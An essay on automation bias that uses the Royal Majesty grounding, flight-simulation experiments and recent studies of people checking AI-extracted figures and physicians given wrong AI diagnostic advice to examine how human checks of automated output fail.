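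Without satellites, the receiver switched to *dead reckoning*. It estimated the ship's position from the last known one, using the heading from the gyrocompass and the speed from the speed log. This method doesn't correct for drift caused by wind and current. The receiver chirped like a wristwatch for less than a second and showed two small codes, "DR" for dead reckoning and "SOL" for the lack of a satellite position. The receiver was in the chart area behind the main console, and nobody noticed the chirp or the codes. It also had a connection for a loud external alarm, but the installer had never wired one up.

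Every hour the officer on watch copied the position shown on the receiver onto the paper chart. The plotted positions followed the planned route, but the wind was pushing the ship west-southwest at about half a knot.

On the second evening the chief officer was looking out for a buoy that marked the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. At 18:45 an object appeared on the radar roughly where and when he expected it, and it coincided with the buoy's symbol on an electronic map laid over the radar picture. The object was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck about 15 miles from the right one. Glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing it by eye. When the master (the captain) telephoned to ask about the buoy, the chief officer said the ship had passed it and that he had detected it on radar. He didn't mention that he hadn't seen it, and the master didn't ask.

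The second officer took over at 20:00. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on radio towers on Nantucket and not normally visible from the shipping lanes. He acknowledged the reports but took no action. The second officer never saw the next buoy, but both times the master asked about it, he said he had. He later testified that he said this because he had "checked the GPS and was on track", and because the radar might have missed the buoy.

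Soon after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water ahead, and again the second officer did nothing. Ten minutes later the ship swerved. The master ran to the bridge, turned on another radar and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. The ship grounded at 22:25, before the helmsman could carry out the master's order to turn. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt. Repairs and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

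### Why the backup agreed with the error

The ship had an alarm for bad GPS positions. The autopilot compared the position from the GPS receiver with its own dead-reckoning estimate. The alarm was designed to sound loudly if the two were more than 200 metres apart, but it never sounded during the voyage.

One reason was a misunderstanding between manufacturers. Raytheon's receiver put the same label, "GP", on every position it sent, whether it came from satellites or from dead reckoning. The receiver also flagged dead-reckoning positions as invalid, and Raytheon assumed that other equipment would read the flag. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, had not programmed the autopilot to do so. Its designers expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blanks, stop sending, or repeat one position. Lützhöft and Dekker attribute the confusion to the shared label. The confusion seems more avoidable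 given the flag, and the NTSB concluded that STN Atlas should have programmed the autopilot to recognise it.

So the autopilot accepted the receiver's estimates as satellite positions and compared them with its own. Suppose the compass and speed log give the ship a velocity *v*, while wind and current add a drift *w* that they don't register. After a time *t*:

- the ship is at start + (*v* + *w*)*t*
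- the receiver's estimate is start + *vt*
- the autopilot's estimate is start + *vt*

Both estimates used the same compass and speed log, so they stayed almost identical however far the ship drifted. A drift of half a knot adds up to 17 miles over about 34 hours.

The autopilot also restarted its position estimate from the receiver's position at regular intervals. This is sensible when the GPS works, because dead reckoning gets worse over time, but it made the alarm much better at catching sudden jumps than slow errors. An error growing at half a knot takes about 13 minutes to reach 200 metres. If the autopilot restarted its estimate more often than that, the alarm would not have sounded even if the autopilot had been able to measure the drift.

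In earlier months, the ship's own superstructure had sometimes blocked the satellite signals for a few minutes. The map then jerked around the screen, and the alarm usually went off. The crew called this "chopping", and the company moved the antenna in February 1995 to fix it. The officers had therefore seen the alarm catch GPS failures, but only ones that made the map jump. Lützhöft and Dekker write that the crew had come to believe that a stable map was a good map.

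### What would have counted as a check

Many things on the bridge seemed to confirm the ship's position, and most of them came from the same receiver.

| What the officers could consult | Did it depend on the GPS receiver? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot's position alarm | Yes | Silent |
| Map over the radar picture | Yes | Showed the ship on its route |
| Hourly marks on the paper chart | Yes | Showed the ship on its route |
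| Loran-C | No | Gave the right position at the grounding, but nobody had plotted from it |
| Depth alarm | No | Still on its harbour setting of 0 metres instead of the usual 3 |
| Buoys, lights and water colour | No | The officers misread or disregarded them |

The hourly marks are the most instructive, because qualified people put real work into them. The master required them, and they could have revealed a mistake in programming the route. They could not reveal a wrong GPS position, because the officers were copying that position. An accountant has the same problem when comparing an AI model's summary of some invoices with a table that the same model extracted from them. The comparison may catch an arithmetic slip, but not an invoice that the model misread.

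Loran-C would have been a good check on the GPS, and the two receivers were close together. The chief officer testified that he compared them at 17:00 and 18:00, and that Loran-C showed the ship about a mile southeast of the GPS position. This is hard to believe, because by then the ship was more than ten miles west of its course. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two. It also found that the depth alarm, at its usual setting, might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

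A person can spoil an independent check, as the chief officer did with the buoy. The radar echo did not depend on the GPS, but he identified it using a map that did. The match was still some evidence that the ship was on course, because most wrong courses would have had no buoy in that spot, and he was unlucky that this one did. He could have improved the test by checking the buoy's light, since the right buoy flashed four times every 20 seconds and the other once every 2.5 seconds. When glare prevented this, he could have told the master that the identification was uncertain.

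The second officer did more damage. The master was asking for a sighting, which would have been evidence from outside the navigation system. The second officer reported the GPS position as a sighting, so the master believed he had two sources when he had one. An employee who tells a manager "yes, I checked" because an AI model's figures looked right misleads the manager in the same way.

### Over-reliance, or reasonable people with poor instruments

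The NTSB listed the probable cause as the officers' over-reliance on the automated system, the cruise line's failure to train them, deficiencies in the system's design and procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. In the agency's view, the officers were "sailing the map display" when they should have been using buoys and lookouts. After more than three years of reliable GPS, they may have thought they no longer needed to follow the old practice of using two independent sources. They had also fallen into what the researchers Wiener and Curry had earlier called a *primary/backup inversion*. They ignored the codes on the receiver, which were the main sign of a GPS failure, and waited for the alarm, which was the backup.

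Lützhöft and Dekker start from a different principle, *local rationality*, which holds that people do reasonable things given their knowledge, goals and limited resources. They therefore ask why each action made sense to the officers at the time. The codes were about one-sixth the size of the position figures, which looked the same whether or not they came from satellites, so an officer who checked the receiver for a position would still find one. Lützhöft and Dekker distinguish *available* data, which can later be shown to have been there, from *observable* data, which help people notice something they didn't expect. By that standard, the codes were never observable, although they were available for 34 hours.

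The same reasoning covers much of the rest of the voyage. A difference between two sets of coordinates is hard to interpret without plotting both. The master kept coming to the bridge, looking at the chart and leaving satisfied, which the officers may have taken as approval. The second officer had no reason to doubt the position he inherited, and lookouts report all sorts of things. Lützhöft and Dekker conclude that the officers missed no warnings, because nothing seemed like a warning to them.

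They also accuse the NTSB of falling back on the idea that people should have tried harder, which is only partly fair. The agency made 28 new recommendations to the cruise line, the Coast Guard, manufacturers and industry bodies, and many of them concern equipment and training. It thought the ship probably would not have grounded if the automation had suited its users. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* makes the opposite complaint, that the agency focused on automation and almost entirely ignored basic seamanship.

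The two accounts conflict over the alarm. The NTSB accepted that the officers probably didn't know about its limitation, but still called it inappropriate for them to rely on it alone. Lützhöft and Dekker ask why anyone would install a warning system if the crew must go on doing all the manual checks. The NTSB's rule is better for a ship near shoals, because plotting a Loran-C position would have taken very little effort. But Lützhöft and Dekker are probably right that a crew with an alarm won't keep doing all the manual checks, so a company that wants them done has to make the crew do them. This company's written instructions required a position check at least every 30 minutes but didn't say how to do it or tell officers to compare the GPS with Loran-C.

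Local rationality is least convincing as an explanation of why the second officer reported seeing a buoy he had not seen. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that, to him, this may have meant the same as reporting that the ship had passed the buoy's position. That may be so, but the master's written guide told officers to call him if they failed to sight a navigation mark by the expected time, and they did not need to understand the GPS to follow it. If local rationality can make even this report reasonable, it can probably do the same for almost anything.

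### Who should answer

The NTSB attributes responsibility to the officers, the cruise line, the manufacturers and the bodies that set standards. The cruise line let the second officer go after the accident, and he was no longer in the country to answer later questions, such as whether he had heard fishermen trying to radio a cruise ship that evening.

He had joined the ship on 1 May and had been standing watches alone for less than three weeks. He had trained on the navigation system for three weeks on the job, without an exam. The manufacturer sold a course, but the company had not bought it and no regulation required it to. He had no control over the cable, the label or the silent alarm, so blaming him for the ship being 17 miles off course would put him in a moral crumple zone. But it seems fair to hold him responsible for what he told the master, because he did control that.

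Lützhöft and Dekker argue that the officers acted reasonably, but the same defence works for the people who designed, installed and bought the equipment. Lützhöft and Dekker say that whoever moved the antenna probably saw no reason to do the job differently, and that nobody had told the installers that the receiver might send anything but valid positions. If the argument is applied consistently, nobody is to blame. An organisation can still be accountable, because it can be required to explain an accident and pay for it even if everyone in it acted reasonably. The cruise line is the natural candidate, since it could have paid for the course and had the external alarm connected.

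### The dispute over complacency

In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) criticized explanations based on *automation complacency*, which means monitoring an automated system too little to catch its failures. They argued that the term replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into things researchers can measure, that no evidence could refute it, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. Many people would say the Royal Majesty's officers missed the codes because they were complacent, but this explanation can easily become circular if the evidence of their complacency is that they missed the codes.

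Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 by defending three related concepts: mental workload, trust in automation, and situation awareness, which is roughly a person's grasp of what is going on around them. They argued that researchers can measure these concepts through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own reports, and that each is distinct from how well a person performs. If so, the explanation need not be circular, because someone who measures an operator's trust before a failure can find that high trust did not lead to a missed signal. But complacency was not one of the three concepts, so the reply is at best an indirect defence of it.

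A more direct one is *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review that finds complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated system for their attention. This claim is falsifiable, which answers part of Dekker and Hollnagel's objection. The claim fits the busy departure from Bermuda, when the receiver chirped, better than the quiet hours when officers copied down positions beside the code "DR".

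Calling someone complacent also blames them. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes the researchers Moray and Inagaki, who wrote that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". Judging that someone monitored too little requires a standard for how much is enough, and the cruise line had set none for comparing the GPS with anything else.

The two sides have not converged. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, still described two "fundamentally divergent" approaches, one that judges an individual's thinking against a norm and one based on distributed cognition. People also still cite over-reliance to explain accidents. Too much reliance on an electronic chart was a suspected factor when a cruise ship hit a pier in Alaska in 2022, according to Marine Log's *Overreliance on ECDIS seen as factor in cruise ship strike on Alaska pier*.

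The grounding of the Royal Majesty cannot settle the dispute, because nobody recorded how often the ship's officers looked at the receiver or what else they were attending to. Experimenters can record both in a laboratory.

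## Laboratory experiments on people who monitor automated systems

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have run experiments in which people monitor a machine that fails at preset times, and have counted how many of the failures people miss. Most of these experiments use simplified flight simulations. Some measure automation complacency, which is monitoring a machine too little, and others measure automation bias, which is using a machine's advice in place of other information.

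Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not report it, as the Royal Majesty's officers did when the position alarm did not sound. A *commission error* is following a machine's wrong advice, either without checking it or despite other evidence. A pharmacist makes an omission error by handing over two drugs that are dangerous together because the software gave no warning, and a commission error by dispensing a wrong dose that the software printed.

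### When watching competes with other work

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the first experiments to measure complacency. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored the engines for malfunctions. The routine sometimes missed a malfunction, and the participant was supposed to notice it. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

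People using an automated routine whose reliability stayed constant caught 33% of the engine malfunctions it missed, while those whose routine varied in reliability caught 82%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring the engines was their only task, people caught about 97% of malfunctions, regardless of how reliable the routine was. People were therefore able to detect the malfunctions, but did so poorly when they had two other tasks and the routine's reliability stayed constant.

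*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, attributed such results to competition for people's attention. People see the effects within seconds if they neglect the steering, but usually nothing happens if they neglect the automated task. They therefore learn to look at it less, and are probably looking at something else when the machine fails.

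Parasuraman and Manzey thought automation bias, like complacency, comes partly from inattention, since people who don't look at the gauges can't notice that they contradict the machine. Some people also look at the contrary evidence without taking it in. Their review found complacency and bias in both experts and novices, and concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency.

On this account, some neglect seems fairly sensible. A manager who reads AI summaries between meetings has other work that will visibly suffer if they stop to check each figure. The 82% result also suggests a remedy that nobody in these experiments tried. An employer could plant a few known errors among the outputs that staff review, which would give the reviewers a reason to keep looking. The employer would also learn roughly what share of errors they catch, which is the quantity *d* in the earlier arithmetic.

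### An aid that raised accuracy and caused new mistakes

*Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes an experiment that compared people who had a machine with people who had none, which the 1993 experiments did not do. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge went into a red zone.

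Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and said what to do about them. The experimenters warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong directions, and that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid was silent about six and wrong about another six. The average student did as follows:

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
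|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 correct | 71.85 correct |
| 6 events that the aid did not announce | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
| 6 events with a wrong directive | 3.92 directives followed | No directives to follow |
| All 100 events | 88.67 correct | 83.68 correct |

With the aid, the students gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the events where it failed. The aid therefore helped overall, by about five responses, if every error is equally serious. If the errors it caused had been twice as serious as ordinary ones, the students would have done better without it. Its advantage would also have disappeared if it had failed on 20 events instead of 12 and the students had relied on it just as much.

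The comparison isn't quite even, because Skitka counted any response to the six unannounced events as noticing, even the wrong button, but counted only the right button on the ordinary events. Students without the aid may have noticed nearly everything but often pressed the wrong button. If so, the aid mainly helped people choose what to do, and made them worse at noticing.

Students followed the aid's wrong directives even though they thought it was sometimes wrong. They estimated that about 82% of its directives were right, when the true figure was 94%. Every student with the aid also remembered that the gauges and the map were accurate. Yet only one of them followed none of the six wrong directives, and almost a quarter followed all six.

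Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, and the correlation was stronger for commission errors (0.66) than for omission errors (0.44). But the students answered the questionnaire at the end, so those who had followed the aid all along may only have been describing what they had done. The correlations therefore don't establish that relying on the aid caused the errors.

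### A second person, an order and a warning

In another experiment, Skitka tested whether a second person would help, as on a ship, where navigators catch one another's errors. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch for events and worked through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

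Adding a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, but the real pairs evidently missed well over 10%.

One likely reason is that the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to do. Another is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share a task. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. And unlike the plotter on a ship, a co-pilot could finish every multiplication problem without looking at the numbers that needed checking. So whether any of the people assigned to check something need it to be right for their own work may matter more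 than how many of them there are.

Skitka also told one group of students beforehand that they *could* check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and told another group that they *must*. Neither the order to check nor adding the word "Verify" to each directive on the screen significantly reduced either kind of error. The word appeared with both right and wrong directives, so it did not indicate which ones needed checking. The notice under many chatbots' answers that the chatbot can make mistakes has the same weakness.

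Training reduced commission errors, in which people follow a wrong directive, but not omission errors. A third group of students learned that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, what the two kinds of error are, and how to avoid them. They followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 in the group that heard only that they could check.

A few minutes of explanation reduced the share of wrong directives that Skitka's students followed by about a third. That is a worthwhile improvement, although the trained students still followed more than four in ten. Parasuraman and Manzey's review states that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is true if "prevent" means "eliminate", but a reader could easily take it to mean that training is useless. Skitka tested the students straight after the training, so it is unclear how long the benefit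 lasts.

It makes sense that training would help more with commission errors than with omission errors, because a directive gives people an occasion to check. Someone who has heard that chatbots invent sources can look up every source in a report, but the same warning won't help them identify an important study the report left out. To catch omissions, they would have to check at regular intervals without being prompted, or do part of the work themselves before reading the machine's version.

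### Whether accountability makes people check

Organisations ask for signatures partly in the hope that people will check something more carefully if they are accountable for it. Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found some support for this in another simulated flight experiment, reported in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Participants held accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias.

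Accountability worked less well with professional pilots. Experimenters had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and held some of them accountable for their performance. This imposed accountability had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it, and made fewer errors.

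The experimenters found this second pattern only when they reanalyzed the data, and it doesn't show that feeling accountable caused the checking, because conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Even if the feeling does matter, an employer can require a signature much more easily than it can make someone feel accountable.

The pilots also tended to remember seeing cues that they had expected but that were not there. An employee who says "yes, I checked" may therefore be sincere but wrong, so a record of what the person opened is better evidence than their memory.

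Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) kept such a record in *Check the box!*. They asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to act as recruiters and pick the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard, which the participants understood to be automated, rated the applicants. For each job, it overrated two people who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it had failed to recognise. Participants could discover these errors by opening the applicants' details.

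One group of participants received only basic instructions. A second group also read that European data protection law required them to verify the dashboard's assessments, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. A third group read instead that similar systems make errors and that it was essential to check.

The group with the legal duty reported feeling more responsible, but they opened an average of 10.5 detailed pages for the first job, not significantly more than the basic group's 8.3, and chose no better. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that accountability improves performance when people answer for how they decide, but not when they answer for the outcome. That seems to fit their experiment poorly, since this group expected to explain its reasoning. They also suggest, more convincingly, that people in experiments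 already expect someone to judge them, so an extra reminder adds little.

Participants who were warned about errors checked more, viewing an average of 15.2 detailed pages for the first job. They didn't make better choices, although they rated their own decisions more highly than the basic group did. For the second job, the clearest increase was in time spent reading applicants' conversations with a chatbot, but those conversations could not reveal the dashboard's errors. Every group picked more than four of the five right applicants on average, which left little room to improve. Across all participants, those who looked at more of the details tended to choose better, so checking in the right place probably helped.

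Nobody in these experiments risked losing a licence or being sued. Such consequences might well have a stronger effect, but they might also make people reject more correct answers to be safe. On the evidence so far, accountability sometimes makes people check more when they have an easy way to do so, and an employer probably can't count on a signature to produce careful checking.

### Checking figures that an AI supposedly extracted

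Reviewing written AI output differs from watching gauges because the reader has no joystick to operate at the same time, and the output stays available until the reader has finished with it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied a task much closer to this with 2,784 people in the United States, recruited online. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to say whether the figure was right. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand so that they could control the mistakes.

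Beck and colleagues varied three things at random. Some participants had to correct any figure they marked as wrong, while others only had to mark it. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants were told that the most accurate tenth would earn a bonus of 75 pence on top of the £1.95 fee. The researchers then scored everyone on the remaining seven tables, four of which came with wrong figures.

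People who had to type a correction rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, so *d* and *f* in the earlier arithmetic both fell. Beck and colleagues stress the danger of letting more wrong figures through. Overall accuracy was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. Whether the extra step is a bad idea therefore depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong figure than to reject a right one, and for a drug dose it could be much worse.

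Neither the first three figures nor the bonus made a meaningful difference. The first result is surprising because, in earlier experiments cited by Kupfer and colleagues, people who had encountered a system's errors checked it more afterwards. People may become more careful only after errors they notice, and many of these participants will have missed some of the first three. If so, reviewers might learn little from planted errors they miss, unless someone tells them afterwards.

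Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,200 of them had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier, and the more sceptical half were more accurate. They caught more wrong figures, although they also rejected more right ones. This is a correlation, since researchers cannot assign attitudes at random, and it may not hold elsewhere. In an experiment with aviators, neither general trust in automation nor trust in the specific system predicted how much the aviators used it. They complied with it more when their mental workload was higher.

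Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also write in the *International AI Safety Report* that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and people's accountability. Applying a rate from one of these experiments to a hospital, for example, would be a mistake.

The largest differences in Beck and colleagues' experiment came from the kind of mistake:

| What was wrong with the figure | Share of participants' answers that caught it |
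|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented, such as two digits confused | 82% |
| Taken from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Broke the rules on what counts as a company's emissions | 31% |

Participants could catch a confused digit by comparing two numbers, but to catch the third kind of mistake they had to understand the rules, which were at the bottom of every screen. Another table had a correct figure, but only 21% of participants accepted it. To see that it was correct, they had to know about two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity.

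Suppose a pile contains 100 wrong figures as hard as the ones that broke the rules and 100 right figures as hard as that one. These participants would accept 69 of the wrong figures and 21 of the right ones. About 77% of the figures they accepted would be wrong, compared with half of the pile, so relying on their approval would be worse than picking figures at random.

This is hard to attribute to laziness. Participants spent about 55 seconds on each figure, whether it was right or wrong, and Beck and colleagues think that many were already trying as hard as they could. If so, a bonus could not have made them try harder. An employer who sees staff catch most typing errors in AI-written reports could easily conclude that the review is working, while staff miss most of the mistakes that take an understanding of the subject to spot.

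### When there is no gauge to look at

Skitka's students could have avoided every commission error by looking at a gauge they knew to be accurate. The experiments with simulated flights therefore measure how often people fail to use a check they have. They provide much less evidence about people who have no check, such as the tenant who asked a chatbot about an eviction notice.

The tenant may not be making a commission error in these researchers' sense. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish a weak form of automation bias from a strong one. In the weak form, people follow a machine's advice, or its silence, without consulting readily accessible evidence against it. In the strong form, they know about the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues think the weak form is plausibly linked to negligence.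 Both forms require contrary evidence that the person has or could easily get, so someone who relays an opaque output they cannot test shows neither form.

What counts as readily accessible isn't always obvious. In Beck and colleagues' study, the emissions rules were on the screen throughout, but most participants still accepted figures that broke them. This was arguably negligent for someone who never read the rules, but not for someone who read them carefully and misunderstood them. Both would have given the same answer, so a manager who sees only the signed report cannot tell which of them signed it.

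Experienced operators may also become inexperienced if they only monitor an automated system. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained how in "Ironies of Automation", a paper about industrial plants and other automated processes. Designers automate what they can and leave people with the rest, typically watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires the skill to control the process by hand and the knowledge to work out what is wrong with it, and both fade without use.

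The loss also comes at a bad time, because the operator usually has to take over when something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than running the plant normally. Monitoring needs skill too, since operators can hardly recognise a bad decision if they don't know what a good one looks like. Bainbridge's first irony, as stated in *The ironies of human factors (2025)*, is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human operator's contribution becomes.

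Bainbridge reached this conclusion mainly by reasoning about how people acquire and keep skills, and the experiments here are too short to test it. The 1993 participants had only four half-hour sessions, and Skitka's students had just learned the task. A short experiment can show people failing to use a skill, but not losing one over several years. If Bainbridge is right, a law firm that keeps some drafting for its trainees has solved only part of its problem, because the skill of partners who only review will decline too.

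Bainbridge also raised a problem that practice would not solve. If a company uses a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, it cannot sensibly expect a person to judge whether each decision is right. The person can at most judge whether the decision looks acceptable, and when the person and the computer disagree, it is unclear which to believe. The problem doesn't arise in every task, because some answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, anyone with a calculator can confirm that 8,633 is 89 times 97, even if they wouldn't know how to find those two numbers.

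## Physicians given wrong diagnostic advice

A diagnosis can be about as hard to check as to make. If an AI model suggests that a patient's joint pain is caused by lupus, no quick calculation will confirm it. But a physician is much better placed to check it than the tenant with the eviction notice, because the physician has years of training and can examine the patient again or order a test. About 66% of American physicians already use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, *First, do NOHARM*). Several recent trials have tested what physicians do when the advice is wrong.

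### Planted errors after 20 hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment that Qazi and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to work through six vignettes, which are short written descriptions of patients. They could consult the usual reference works and, if they chose, ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians got error-free recommendations, while the other half got recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six vignettes.

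Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group was which. The group given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first group's top-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the second group.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they include the three vignettes on which both groups got good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, their top-choice accuracy on the other three differed by about 29 points. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the difference was probably larger among those who read the bad advice.

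However, no group worked without ChatGPT. A physician who could not have diagnosed a case alone would have missed it with or without a wrong suggestion, but still scored below a colleague who had read the right one. Part of the gap therefore comes from correct advice raising one group's scores. In a study of 223 health professionals that did have a baseline, wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below it, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education.

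The trial also can't show how much the course helped, because all the physicians had taken it. A few minutes of training helped Skitka's students somewhat, and 20 hours may well have done more, but the course clearly did not fully protect the physicians from wrong advice.

### A citation that stands in for a check

Many medical AI tools now cite sources, partly so that physicians can check the answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested what physicians do with the citations. The assistant in the study, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, and shows the passages it used along with its answer. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each took 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer and passages, judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer,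 and could change their own.

Over the 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Some of the gain may have come from the physicians thinking about each question twice, since none of them reconsidered an answer without CORA.

Whether physicians changed their minds depended heavily on what they thought of the citations:

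| When the physician and CORA disagreed | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right, and the physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| The physician was right, and kept that answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

So physicians who had the right answer almost always kept it if they saw no support for CORA's, but gave it up in 15 of 23 cases if they thought they did. (That makes 17 spoiled answers. In the other six, the physician apparently abandoned a right answer that CORA shared.)

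Reading a cited passage mostly tells the reader whether it fits the answer, though the effort feels like checking. Suppose a question asks which treatment to try first for a mild skin condition, and the AI names a drug that physicians use only after creams have failed. A guideline passage saying that the drug works well for this condition is true and on topic, but it doesn't show that the drug should come first. Chanda and colleagues think the physicians in their study did not reliably distinguish such passages from ones that established the answer.

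The passage is not an independent check on the answer, because the same system supplied both. The physician may never see a paragraph that would have exposed the mistake. The chief officer of the Royal Majesty had a similar problem when he used a GPS-based map to identify a buoy, so the buoy could not independently confirm the GPS position.

The researchers told these physicians not to consult colleagues or textbooks, and withheld the names of the guidelines. After reading the passages, the physicians had only their own knowledge to check with, so it would be unfair to call them careless. In a clinic, they could open the full guideline if they had time.

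The percentages also rest on only 48 decisions in which the physician was right and CORA was wrong. The 95% confidence interval is 17% to 53% for the 8 of 23, and 79% to 100% for the 23 of 25. The difference is probably real, but its size and cause are uncertain. The physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those who were already wavering may have been more inclined both to call a passage supportive and to switch answers. Chanda and colleagues suggest an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with citations of varying quality, which could test whether the citations themselves lead physicians to switch.

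### How much experience protects

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes the best-known earlier result, which comes from a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. With each image, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

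| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop was about 60 points for the least experienced radiologists and 37 for the very experienced, who still got more than half of these images wrong. A real product that was wrong this often would probably not stay in use for long, so the figures are of little help in estimating how many errors get through in hospitals.

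An older study of computer prompts on mammograms found almost the opposite pattern. According to the summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026), the weakest readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the cancers with the prompts, while the six best caught 14.5 points fewer. One explanation is that an aid moves people's performance closer to its own, which helps those who do worse than the aid and hurts those who do better. The paper also cites an experiment in which wrong advice misled clinicians whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to advice.

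Researchers have more recently tried to measure this deference against a proper baseline. For *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family physicians hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every conversation, but physicians saw its suggestions in only some of them. The physicians' lists of up to three diagnoses included the right one 74.6% of the time with the suggestions and 62.3% of the time without them.

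When the assistant was wrong, physicians who could see its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for physicians who could not see it. Much of the apparent deference therefore occurs even without advice, because the physician and the AI make the same mistake. That is understandable here, since the assistant received only the answers to the physician's questions. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, so it could also be due to chance.

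The evidence of copying is weaker still in actual clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients in which some physicians received a chatbot's assessment and others did not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two groups' notes, and their diagnoses and treatment plans did not differ significantly. These results suggest that physicians did not copy the assessments wholesale, but the trial did not plant errors, so it does not show what they would have done with a bad assessment.

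### Whether unaided skill fades

The physicians in these trials mostly learned to diagnose without AI. If Bainbridge was right that skills fade without use, these physicians may be worse at spotting AI mistakes in ten years, and so may their successors.

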